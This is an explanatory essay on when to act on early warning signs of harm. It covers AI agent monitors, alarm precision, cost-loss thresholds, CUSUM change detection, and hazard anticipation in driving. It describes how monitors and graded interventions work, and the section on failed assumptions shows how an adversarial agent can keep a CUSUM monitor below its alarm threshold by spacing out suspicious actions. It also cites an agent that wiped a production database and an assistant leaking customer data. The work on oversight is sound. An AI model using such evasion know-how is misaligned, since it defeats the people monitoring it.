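# Acting on early warning signs of harm before a hazard is confirmed

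## What a precursor of harm is and what acting on one means

A precursor is an observable sign that a later harm is more likely, but it is not itself a harm or a violation of any rule. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have studied precursors for decades because accidents there are rare and precursors are much more common. Precursors now also matter for AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Someone who responds to a precursor can prevent a harm, while someone who responds after the harm can only record it. But most precursors don't lead to harm, and each unnecessary response has drawbacks, so the question is when an early response is justified.

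*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) starts with an example of an office assistant built on a language model. A user asks it to summarise customer feedback and share the summary with the team. The assistant searches the customer database, reads the records, including personal details, and saves what it found to a working file. It then uses an external mail service to prepare an email to the team containing both the summary and the raw customer data. No rule forbids reading the records or saving a file, and the user asked for the email, but together the steps may amount to a data leak.

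### Precursor, confirmed hazard, violation

Suppose we pause the run after the second step. The assistant has personal data in a file and can reach an outside mail service. Nothing has gone wrong, and the assistant may be about to remove every name. This situation is a precursor because it raises the odds of a leak, but we would have to predict what the assistant will do next to claim anything stronger.

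Now let the assistant write the email, and suppose someone opens the draft and finds the customers' addresses pasted below the summary. The email hasn't gone out, but nobody needs a forecast any more, because the danger is there on the screen. That is a confirmed hazard. If the assistant then sends the email, it has broken the company's rule on personal data, which is a violation. (A violation counts as a confirmed hazard too. It may still do no harm, if nobody misuses the data.)

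Where these lines fall depends on what the observer can see. Dhodapkar and Pishori's software mostly goes by which tool the agent used and how sensitive its files were. It cannot read the body of the email, so it labels a carefully cleaned summary and a raw dump the same way. They acknowledge this may inflate their count of violations.

Accident investigators use "precursor" a little differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) applies it to any condition, event or sequence that precedes and leads up to an accident. That definition works well after a crash, but beforehand nobody knows which conditions are leading up to one. The same volume also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that the accident was obviously coming. Corcoran's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) defines a precursor as a situation with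 some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse one, which is easier to use in advance. He writes it almost as a sum, in which an accident is a precursor plus whatever makes things worse, minus whatever would have held them back. In the customer-data run, the missing ingredient is raw data left in the message, and a filter on outgoing mail could hold the leak back.

Corcoran calls a precursor a near miss when very little more was needed for harm to occur, as when a driver runs a red light at a busy intersection and hits nobody. The assistant's equivalent would be if it sent out the raw records and the message bounced because of a typo in the address.

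The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts a degraded condition at a nuclear plant as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. An increase that small would hardly justify shutting down a reactor, but it can justify studying what happened.

### Agents, monitors and what they look at

The assistant in the example is an AI agent, a term with no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. The full sequence of actions and observations is the trajectory, and the part completed so far is the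 prefix.

A monitor is a separate system that watches the agent. It can be a list of forbidden patterns, a statistical model or a second language model, and it may only raise an alarm or may also have the power to intervene. For precursors, the important design choice is how much of the trajectory the monitor considers at once. A step-level monitor evaluates each action separately and would probably approve all the assistant's steps, while a trajectory-level monitor evaluates the sequence as a whole.

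Dhodapkar and Pishori's labels show what the second approach adds. They grade a run as safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated, based on the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. If customer records count as sensitive, reading them puts the run at "mild", and saving them to an ordinary file leaves it there. Sending an external email, which can't be undone, then moves the run directly to "violated". If the agent had read only a routine internal memo, the same email would have left the run at "mild". A monitor therefore needs a record of what the agent read earlier to grade the email correctly.

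The same pattern occurs outside data leaks. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a set of test trajectories, includes a university admissions case in which the agent publishes criteria, revises the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses which applicants suit which faculty. Each step looks like ordinary procedure, but together they suggest that someone is quietly selecting candidates with ties to particular professors. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* uses the term "sequentially contextual harm" for harm that appears only in the combination of steps. Judging the whole sequence gives a monitor more evidence but also more irrelevant material, and the paper found that padding the sequence with unrelated harmless steps made monitors drastically less accurate.

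### Counting right and wrong alarms

A false alarm is a warning or intervention where no harm would have followed. A miss is a harm that came without a timely warning. We compare monitors by their recall, which is the share of harmful cases that set off an alarm, and their false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that do. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the harm occurs.

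None of these is quite what the person receiving an alarm wants to know, which is how likely this alarm is to be right. That is precision, the share of alarms that are right, and it follows from the other three:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

Take a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, which sounds good, and suppose that 8 runs in 100 end in harm. Over 1,000 runs we get:

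| | Harm would follow | No harm would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 72 | 92 |
| No alarm | 8 | 828 |

The monitor raises 164 alarms and 72 of them are correct, so its precision is about 44%. It flags nine-tenths of the harmful runs and only a tenth of the harmless ones, but there are so many more harmless runs that most of the alarms are false.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The same monitor would have a precision of 90% if half of all runs were harmful, but under 1% if one in a thousand were. This matters when reading test results, because researchers choose the base rate of a test set. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for monitors of coding agents, has a training set in which half the trajectories are harmful and a test set in which 8.1% are. The paper describes the lower figure as deliberately conservative, though a company whose agents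 mostly do routine, legitimate work might see a much lower rate.

Lead time is the time or number of steps between a warning and the harm. An alarm raised when the assistant saves its working file gives one step of lead time before the email is sent, while an alarm raised after that gives none, however accurate it is. Some monitors try to gain lead time by estimating the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

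Whether an alarm was false depends on what would have happened without the intervention, and a successful intervention prevents anyone from observing that. If a monitor holds the email and the user deletes the raw records, nobody finds out whether the assistant would have deleted them anyway. Researchers get around this by testing monitors on recorded runs whose outcomes they already know.

Even then they disagree about how to score an early alarm. Felicia and colleagues mark the step at which an agent first departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm, and they count any alert before that step as false, even on a run that later goes wrong. *PreAct-Bench* rewards alarms that they would count as false. It cuts off each harmful run before the first openly unethical step and asks the monitor to predict where the run is heading. Judged by outcome, such an alarm is right,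 since harm did follow. But Felicia and colleagues have a point, because a rule can fire on an innocent line of code unconnected to the later harm, in which case the monitor was right only by luck.

### The graded response

Responses to a precursor range from easy, reversible ones, such as looking closer, slowing down or asking questions, to more disruptive ones, such as halting an activity, banning it or reporting it.

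Of the 164 alarms, 72 are leaks and 92 are false. If the response is to open the draft email and read it, each false alarm wastes perhaps a minute, which is a small loss for finding 72 leaks. Holding the email until the user confirms it is somewhat more disruptive but still easy to defend. Cancelling the whole task is harder to defend because 92 people would lose legitimate work, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the 72 leaks would have been. Suspending the users' accounts or reporting them to the authorities would put 92 people under suspicion for nothing. The evidence is the same in every case, but whether to act on it depends on the response being considered. Decision theory sets the threshold for each response by weighing the harm from acting needlessly against the harm from missing a real leak.

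The lower rungs also produce evidence. Suppose every alarm triggers a second check, also with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, whose mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. About 65 of the 72 harmful runs and about 9 of the 92 harmless ones remain flagged. Precision rises from 44% to about 88%, but overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. The improvement in precision depends heavily on the checks being independent, and the second adds very little if neither can read the body of the email.

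Robotics has an explicit version of the ladder. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a framework for robots that work beside people, ranks four responses (continue, reduce speed, protective stop, emergency stop) and selects the least restrictive one that the safety policy allows. Designs for software agents have similar ladders but differ in what moves the response up a rung:

- In *RATION* (2026) it is the kind of evidence. The system blocks an action that breaks an explicit rule. If the agent has only exceeded a threshold for normal behaviour, the system holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, to avoid interrupting again at the same level of activity. After four such holds the threshold is about five times where it began, which spares a busy agent but also gives a misbehaving one more room.
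- *NEXUS* (2026) goes by severity and strength of evidence together. Several critical violations in a plan lead to a block. With only one, a risk score decides between blocking the plan and asking the user, and medium-severity problems send the plan back for revision.
- In *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) reversibility matters most. The same doubt about whether a piece of work rests on good evidence leads to continued monitoring if someone can undo the work, and to escalation if nobody can.

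*AgentTether* (2026) applies a related idea to the alarm itself, setting the most sensitive thresholds for destructive actions and the least sensitive for gathering information. Such strictness may be practical because few actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million individual agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure relies on Claude's classifications, and the share of whole runs with at least one irreversible action could be much higher.

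OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system the company uses to detect and respond to warning signs in stages. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word fragment) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of activity. If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if the breach is unconfirmed, unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

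### Who acts, and what can go wrong

Two systems, in quite different positions, could respond to the precursor in the customer-data run. The agent has access to what it put in the email, so it can remove the personal details or ask the user whether everyone on the team should see them. Either takes little effort. In Anthropic's data, its coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But most of those stops had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% were to get approval before taking an action. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

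Relying on the agent is risky because the agent may be the problem. It may have misread the request, or an attacker may have hidden instructions in one of the customer messages. A monitor doesn't share the agent's plan, so it may not make the same mistake, but it often has less information and usually acts by interrupting. For instance, the trajectory-level monitor in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

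Both systems raise two opposed worries, one of which is acting too late. Felicia and colleagues cite a startup's coding assistant that wiped the company's production database in July 2025 after a series of actions that had looked harmless. They also compare two imaginary monitors that are equally accurate. One raises its alarm at step 4 of 20, and the other at the last step, when people can only find out what happened.

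The other worry is acting when nothing is wrong. Anthropic observes that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Monitors can also raise too many alarms. Felicia and colleagues tested one with 847 pattern-matching rules that flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but over three-quarters of its alerts came on harmless steps, before any violation. The National Academy of Engineering describes the same tension in industrial reporting systems, where significant events go unreported if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, false alarms can overwhelm the system and people come to think it has little value.

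## How much evidence justifies an early response

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when a warning justifies acting, called the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to Ångström in 1922. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) explains it with the example of an outdoor event planned for Saturday. Cancelling costs C whatever the weather, and going ahead costs L if it rains. If the probability of rain is p, going ahead costs pL on average, so the organiser should cancel when p is greater than C/L.

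### A single decision

Cancelling the event avoids the whole loss, but most responses to a precursor avoid only part of it. Let r be the fraction of the loss that a response averts, and c what the response costs. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Responding costs c plus the harm that gets through anyway, which is p(1 − r)L. Responding is therefore cheaper when

$$c + p(1-r)L < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{rL}$$

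Suppose the office assistant may be about to email customer records, a leak would cost $10,000, and stepping in before the email goes out would avert 80% of that loss, or $8,000. If pausing the run so that someone can read the draft costs $5, a pause is justified when the probability of a leak is above 5/8,000, or about 0.06%. If shutting down the whole task costs $500, a shutdown is justified when the probability is above 6.25%.

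We can use the thresholds to tell when an alarm should change our response. If 8% of runs end in harm, a run flagged by the monitor in the earlier example has a 44% chance of harm, which justifies either a pause or a shutdown. An unflagged run still has a chance of about 1%, roughly fifteen times the threshold for a pause, so we should pause every run and use the alarm only to decide whether to shut down. If only one run in a thousand ends in harm, the chance is about 0.9% for a flagged run and about 0.01% for an unflagged one. We should then pause only the flagged runs, and an alarm never justifies a shutdown.

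### What the response achieves

Most work on monitors goes into estimating p, and r is easy to forget. For a single decision with fixed losses, a threshold on a well-calibrated risk score is optimal. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) credits this result to Chow (1970). The paper also points out that two runs can carry the same risk while one is much easier to rescue, and then no single threshold on risk is right for both.

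Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed AI agents doing simulated household tasks up to a chosen step, then tried each option from that point: let the agent continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. Among runs that a monitor gave more than a 70% chance of failing, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, because in those the expert would have failed too. Making the risk estimates better calibrated did not help, since it changes the estimates without separating these two groups. Training the monitor to predict the value of intervening instead of the chance of failure cut the average loss relative to the best available choice from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where a successful run is worth about 1.

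*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower an agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often restarted attempts succeed. We can reproduce these figures by assuming that half of all runs would fail without a restart, and that the monitor is right about 90% of those runs and 90% of the rest. It then restarts half of all runs, including 5% of the total that would have succeeded. If restarts never work, the success rate falls by 5 points. If they work 80% of the time, the restarted runs produce 40 points of success, for a net gain of 35 after subtracting the 5 lost.

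In this example, the cost of responding falls entirely on runs that were going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a version of the threshold for that situation. Let p be the agent's ordinary failure rate, r the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by pr − (1 − p)d, which is positive only when

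$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

One test of intervention used a critic, a small language model that watched an agent and, when it predicted failure, either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Given one failing and one successful run, the critic ranked the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet on a set of factual questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% under the least damaging form of intervention. In a pilot on household tasks with another agent, intervention rescued about 12% of runs that would have failed and derailed about 56% of runs that would have succeeded, so it should help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test intervention raised its success rate by 2.8 points. These results show that a monitor's accuracy alone cannot determine whether to act on its warnings. I would not read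 them as a general case against intervening, because both interventions were crude and the only loss at stake was an unfinished task.

Low stakes also explain a result from robotics. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examines how many false alarms are acceptable from a monitor on a simulated robot arm if each alarm stops the attempt and resets the scene. Even a perfect detector that spotted every failure at the first step could interrupt only 2.0–3.3% of the good attempts before the resets lost more than they saved. A failed attempt in these tests only ran out of time, a loss about a fifth as large as that from a reset, whereas a false alarm required both a reset and a fresh attempt. One real monitor, tuned to a 5% false-positive rate, had an actual rate of 7.25%, well above its break-even rate of 1.01%. If a failed attempt could crush somebody's hand, L would be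 far larger, which would justify many more false alarms.

### Waiting for one more step

So far we have compared acting with never acting. Often we can also wait to see what the agent does next before deciding. Waiting brings better evidence, but a later response may achieve less.

Keep the loss at 10,000 and the cost of a shutdown at 500. Suppose that shutting down now averts 90% of the loss. After one more step we will know for certain whether harm is coming, but a shutdown will then avert only 50%. The average costs are:

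- never acting: 10,000p
- acting now: 500 + 1,000p
- waiting: 5,500p, because we pay for the shutdown and the remaining half of the loss only if harm is coming.

Acting now beats never acting when p is above 5.6%. But it beats waiting only when p is above 11.1%.

| Chance of harm | Never act | Act now | Wait one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 530 | 165 |
| 8% | 800 | 580 | 440 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 700 | 1,100 |

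At 8%, someone who applied the one-shot rule would shut the task down and be right that this beats doing nothing, but waiting would have been cheaper still. If we write r₀ for the fraction averted now and r₁ for the fraction averted after waiting, acting now is best when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c}{(r_0 - r_1)\,L}$$

provided that a late response is still worth its cost. What matters is how much effectiveness we lose by waiting. If a shutdown would still avert 80% after the next step, we should wait unless p is above 33%. If it would avert only 20%, the limit drops to 6.7%. And if the next step is the email itself, so that nothing can be done afterwards, waiting is the same as never acting and the limit is back to 5.6%.

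This assumes that the next step settles the matter, which it usually doesn't. If it is only another check with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, waiting becomes a worse option because we will miss some harms and shut down some harmless runs. The threshold for acting at once then falls from 11.1% to 9.2%. Jewson and colleagues treat a related case in which the response gets more expensive with time, as when a venue charges more for cancelling on Friday than on Thursday. To decide on Thursday, the organiser also needs to know the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to cancel and the chance of rain if it isn't. They tested the method on artificial temperature forecasts, where it beat three simpler strategies.

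The robot tests give an indication of how quickly r falls in practice. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored failed attempts to earlier points and tried again from there. With a simple recovery manoeuvre, 33 of 66 failures had at least one point from which the robot had at least an even chance of finishing. The last such point typically came at step 64 of 220, but the monitor that watched for lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

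#### What cannot be undone

Irreversibility can favour either acting or waiting, depending on whether the harm or the response can't be undone. Economists call the case for waiting quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher introduced it in 1974 for projects that might permanently damage the environment, and *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) describes it as the benefit lost by ignoring what could be learned by delaying. By the same reasoning, we should be slow to delete an agent's work or report its user to the police.

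Waiting for more evidence is harder to justify when the harm is irreversible. Climate policy carries risks either way, since money spent on cutting emissions may turn out to be wasted but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best if we learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a fast-approaching tipping point favour early action. The prospect of better information does not always justify more caution in the meantime. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) found that it does so for every kind of information only under a restricted class of preferences.

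A pause that does little harm itself can avoid much of this dilemma. Suppose a pause causes a loss of 5 and freezes the situation while we find out whether harm is coming, so that a shutdown afterwards still averts 90% of the harm. The average loss is then 5 + 1,500p, where p is the probability of harm. This is lower than the loss from simply waiting once p is above about 0.13%, and lower than the loss from an immediate shutdown until p reaches 99%. At a risk of 8%, the average loss is 125 for pausing, 440 for waiting and 580 for shutting down immediately. These figures apply only if the pause freezes the danger, as it would with an unsent email, but not with data that an outside server already holds or a robot holding a heavy object over someone's foot.

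If OpenAI's staff cannot disprove a serious flag within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. By this calculation, investigating before pausing makes sense only if a pause would be very disruptive or if little can go wrong in that time.

### Adding up weak signs

One weak sign seldom lifts p above the threshold for a costly response, but several might. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. It assumes that observations follow one pattern until some unknown moment and another afterwards. The aim is to find the rule that detects the change soonest for a given rate of false alarms.

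Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the field to quality control in factories. Shewhart's control chart compared each measurement with fixed limits and ignored the ones before it, much as a step-level monitor does. That works for large changes but is slow to pick up small ones. In 1954 Page proposed keeping a running total instead, a method now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". After each observation, the total S changes as follows:

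$$S_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\; S + \log\frac{\text{probability of the observation in a bad run}}{\text{probability of the observation in an ordinary run}}\right)$$

The logarithm is positive when the observation is more typical of bad runs and negative when it is more typical of ordinary ones. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold.

Suppose the warning sign is the agent opening a file its task doesn't call for, which happens in 30% of steps in bad runs and 10% in ordinary runs. Each time it happens, S rises by log(0.3/0.1), or about 1.10. Each step without it lowers S by about 0.25. In a bad run, S rises by an average of 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.15 per step, so it takes roughly 20 steps to reach a threshold of 3. In an ordinary run, S tends to fall by about 0.12 per step and mostly stays near zero.

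The floor at zero stops an agent from building up credit for ordinary steps. Without it, 100 ordinary steps would lower S to about −12, and if the agent then went wrong, S would take about 75 steps to return to zero.

An ordinary run will still reach the threshold by chance now and then. The standard theory, surveyed in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), guarantees that with a threshold of b, false alarms are on average at least e^b steps apart. For b = 3, that is only 20 steps. The guarantee is loose, and the average in our example is about 230 steps. Even so, about one in six ordinary runs of 50 steps would set off an alarm.

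Raising the threshold by 1 makes false alarms roughly 2.7 times rarer and adds about 6.5 steps of delay. More generally, if α is the false-alarm rate we are willing to accept per step, the shortest possible average delay is about

$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D}$$

where D is the average rise in S per step once the run has gone bad. No method can do much better than this when α is small, and CUSUM achieves it. A better sign therefore helps far more than a better threshold. If the agent opened an unneeded file in 60% of bad steps instead of 30%, D would be 0.75 and S would reach 3 in about 4 steps.

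#### Shiryaev's version

CUSUM produces a score, but the threshold rule needs a probability. Shiryaev's Bayesian method supplies one. It starts from an assumed chance ρ that a run which has been fine so far goes bad at the next step. If p is the current probability that the run has gone bad, and Λ is how many times likelier the new observation is in a bad run than in an ordinary one, the update is

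$$\tilde p = p + (1-p)\rho, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{\tilde p\,\Lambda}{\tilde p\,\Lambda + (1-\tilde p)}$$

With the same sign as before and ρ = 1%, opening one unneeded file at the start brings p to 2.9%. A second in a row raises it to 10.9%, and a third to 28.6%. If every bad run ends in a leak unless someone intervenes, the second file puts p above our 6.25% threshold for a shutdown. A step without the sign after the second file would lower p to 9.4%.

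Shiryaev also worked out when to stop if each step of delay after the change has a fixed cost and a false alarm has another. The best policy is to stop as soon as p passes a fixed limit, and that limit already takes account of what we could learn by waiting. The trade between delay and false alarms is much like CUSUM's. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, cutting the probability of a false alarm from 12% to 0.56% doubled the average delay, from 6.9 observations to 13.9. (There are other ways to get p. Some monitors for AI agents use a Markov chain, which projects the run forward from its current state.)

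#### Running out of steps

A monitor that takes an average of 20 steps to raise an alarm is too slow if the harm arrives after 10. Much of the classical theory was developed for factories and other processes that run indefinitely, whereas an agent's run may end before enough evidence accumulates. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed recorded sequences of four agent tasks through a monitor with a threshold of almost exactly 3. The monitor raised an alarm in 31 sequences, and the other 17 ended before it could.

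*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares a CUSUM monitor built for AI agents, which keeps a running total, with a simpler monitor that does not. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when a run continued for at least nine steps after things started to go wrong, but only 9 points higher when three steps or fewer remained. In a collection of failures recorded by other researchers, 61% ended within three steps of going wrong, and neither monitor caught any of those. For such failures we would have to act on a single sign or not at all, which in practice limits us to responses that use few resources and cause little disruption.

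### When the assumptions fail

So far we have treated the costs as known, but they are usually guesses. Suppose our estimate of L could be ten times too high or too low, and an alarm gives a 0.9% chance of harm. The threshold for a pause then lies between 0.006% and 0.6%, so a pause is justified anywhere in that range. The threshold for a shutdown lies between 0.6% and 62.5%, so whether a shutdown is justified depends on the true value of L. The cost of responding is also uncertain, since it includes later harms that happen because recipients have stopped acting on alarms.

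Measuring r is also hard. Jain and Vedam ran coding agents 194 times on 19 software problems and used 130 of those runs to test whether restarting a run works better than letting it continue. For one model, restarting seemed to raise the success rate by 2.3 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. None of the 103 comparisons met their standard of evidence for preferring either option. They note that a different statistical method might have resolved some of them.

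CUSUM in its basic form also treats each sign as independent of the last. Suppose our agent tries to open an unneeded file, gets an error and tries twice more. S rises by 1.10 each time, to 3.3, and sets off the alarm, although only one odd thing has happened. The remedy in Xie and colleagues' survey is to calculate how likely each observation is given all the earlier ones. The second and third attempts would then add little to S, because a retry after an error is common in any run. But this requires knowing how likely a retry is in both kinds of run, and there may be hardly any data on bad runs.

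The method also assumes that a bad run keeps showing the same warning signs, and that assumption can also fail. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies change detection to the point where a language model starts making things up. It cites a finding that detectors can spot the first invented word fragment fairly easily but do no better than guessing on the ones that follow. In that case, a running total accumulates little evidence and may even fall while the model is still making things up.

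CUSUM also requires a baseline for ordinary runs, which changes whenever a company changes its model, tools or customers. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one language model and moved it to another doing the same tasks, where it flagged 75% of the healthy runs. It worked well again after recalibration on the new model, so the sign was still informative and only the baseline was out of date. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends monitoring for such shifts in their own right and recalibrating when one occurs.

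Base rates are harder to track than baselines because harm is rare, and a company may see too few cases to estimate how often it happens. Test sets are a poor substitute because attacks are much more common in them than in ordinary use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that attacks made up between 39% and 81% of the test sets other researchers had used. Anyone who took p from such a set would shut down agents on evidence that, in ordinary use, barely justifies checking them.

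I would least trust the assumption that the monitored party doesn't react to monitoring. Machine parts can't react to a control chart, but an attacker who controls the agent and knows our rule can exploit it. One unneeded file raises S by 1.10, and five quiet steps bring it back to zero, so the attacker can open one such file every six steps indefinitely without S ever exceeding 1.10. That is well above the ordinary rate of one in ten. A lower threshold would catch this, but it would also flag many innocent runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* concludes that statistical monitoring isn't enough for short deployments, which also need limits on what the agent can access and checks while it runs. Such limits don't require an estimate of p.

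### Threats that nobody can quantify

Sometimes nobody can honestly estimate p, because the harm has never happened or the technology is new. The precautionary principle, which has influenced law in many countries, is meant for this situation. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes its strongest form, in which those who create a potential risk carry the burden of proof and regulators must act even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

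A serious argument for acting before the probability of harm can be estimated is that knowledge often arrives after the harm. A rule that requires an estimate first would prevent any response to dangers too new to have one, and being unable to estimate a probability is not evidence that it is small. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts part of this argument, comparing precaution to insurance and agreeing that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster.

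Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks of their own. Someone who shuts down an agent because it might leak patient records may also stop it from reordering a hospital's medicines. If we must avoid every step that might cause serious harm, we can neither run the agent nor stop it. Sunstein concludes that the strong precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing", since it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. In practice, people escape the paralysis by noticing only some of the risks, usually those of the new thing rather than those of the precaution.

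I find this convincing against the strong form. It doesn't apply to weaker forms, such as the "prudent avoidance" that Granger Morgan proposed in 1989 for the electromagnetic fields around power lines, which asks only for precautions that are reasonable given what they cost. The threshold rule can also still be useful without an estimate of p, because we can use it to calculate how likely the harm would have to be to justify the response. For the pause in our example, that is 0.06%, and most people would accept that a vague but plausible threat is at least that likely. For the shutdown, it is 6.25%, and being unable to rule out the harm doesn't show that it is that likely.

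Using the rule to find the probability that justifies acting fails when the possible loss is so large that almost any probability is enough. With L at ten billion, the shutdown is justified at a probability of about one in sixteen million, which nobody can distinguish from zero. The same reasoning would justify almost any response to almost any story about disaster, including stories in which the shutdown causes the disaster.

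## Anticipation in driving, by people and by automated vehicles

Drivers respond to precursors many times on an ordinary trip, usually without estimating p. They slow down when a ball rolls into the road or when brake lights come on three cars ahead. Psychologists have tested this skill for decades, and some have compared the test results with crash records, so we can ask whether drivers can anticipate hazards and also whether doing so prevents harm.

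### Precursors that move and precursors that hide

In *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, Crundall divides road hazards by the kind of precursor they have. A behavioural precursor is the future hazard itself, seen before it becomes dangerous. For example, a woman on the pavement who glances over her shoulder and turns towards a crossing is a precursor, and she becomes the hazard when she steps into the road. An environmental precursor is a part of the scene that could conceal a hazard, such as a parked van with somebody behind it. A driver can predict the woman's step from her visible movement, but the person behind the van is hidden, so the driver has to know from experience what vans can conceal.

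The woman might step out at any moment, so a driver needs to keep checking on her. The van matters only once the car is so close that someone emerging would force the driver to brake or swerve, so a late look at it may be good timing. In a driving simulator study, Crundall, Chapman and colleagues found that learners were especially likely to miss hazards that the surroundings concealed (*Some hazards are more attractive than others*, 2012). Even the driving instructors in that study looked at environmental precursors later than at other precursors.

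To test prediction alone, Crundall showed people films shot through a windscreen and cut to a black screen just before the hazard appeared. The viewers then said what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next, for up to six points. Freezing the last frame would have given everyone time to study the clues, and other researchers had found that experienced drivers did no better than novices on frozen clips. One experiment compared 15 novices with 15 drivers who had held a licence for at least three years. The experienced drivers scored about equally well on behavioural hazards and on hazards hidden from view. The novices scored fairly close to them on behavioural hazards but much worse on hidden ones.

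In another experiment, with 42 drivers, Crundall varied how early the film stopped:

| Where the film stopped | Share of points scored | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the precursor first appeared, about 1.25 seconds before the latest stopping point | 56.9% | 3.7 |
| About 0.8 seconds before the latest stopping point | 79.1% | 4.0 |
| Immediately before the hazard | 88.1% | 4.3 |

With a little over a second of extra film, predictions improved from rough guesses to fairly reliable ones. A car doing 50 km/h covers about 17 metres in that time, so a driver who waits for the better prediction has much less room to act on it. The experienced drivers kept their advantage at all three stopping points.

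These scores probably overstate how well drivers anticipate hazards on the road, because viewers have to guess when the screen goes black. A driver with a weak hunch may not act on it. The experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms. Crundall included ten films without a hazard to discourage guessing, but they did not count towards the scores, so a person who expected a hazard in every film would have lost no points.

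In the official British hazard perception test, part of getting a licence since 2002, candidates watch short films and press a button when they see a hazard developing. Each film has a scoring window, and an earlier press within the window earns more points, up to five. A press before the window earns nothing. In the official guidance's example, pressing at the first sight of a parked car neither gains nor loses marks, but pressing when its indicator starts to flash scores. So the test rewards a response to a car that is about to move, but not wariness of parked cars in general. Felicia and colleagues similarly counted any alert before an AI agent's first unauthorised step as false, though British candidates lose no marks for pressing early. The test also doesn't record why a candidate pressed, so, as Crundall points out, someone who presses for something unconnected with the hazard can still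 get full marks.

### From looking to acting

Another way to measure anticipation is to track where drivers look. *Attentional Control in Young Drivers* (Yahoodik, 2020) illustrates the usual method with a truck parked just before a pedestrian crossing. The target zone is the corner of the truck, where somebody could emerge. The launch zone is the stretch of road from which a driver ought to check that corner. A driver who looks at the target zone while passing through the launch zone scores 1 for that scene, and a driver who looks too late or never looks scores 0.

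Researchers have to decide where each launch zone begins. In *Age-Related Differences in Vehicle Control and Eye Movement Patterns at Intersections*, a study of older and middle-aged drivers, the zone for the first glance began about 30 feet before the stop line, and a second zone began when the driver pressed the accelerator to cross. Two raters who did not know the drivers' ages coded the glances for this second zone and could not classify about 7% of them.

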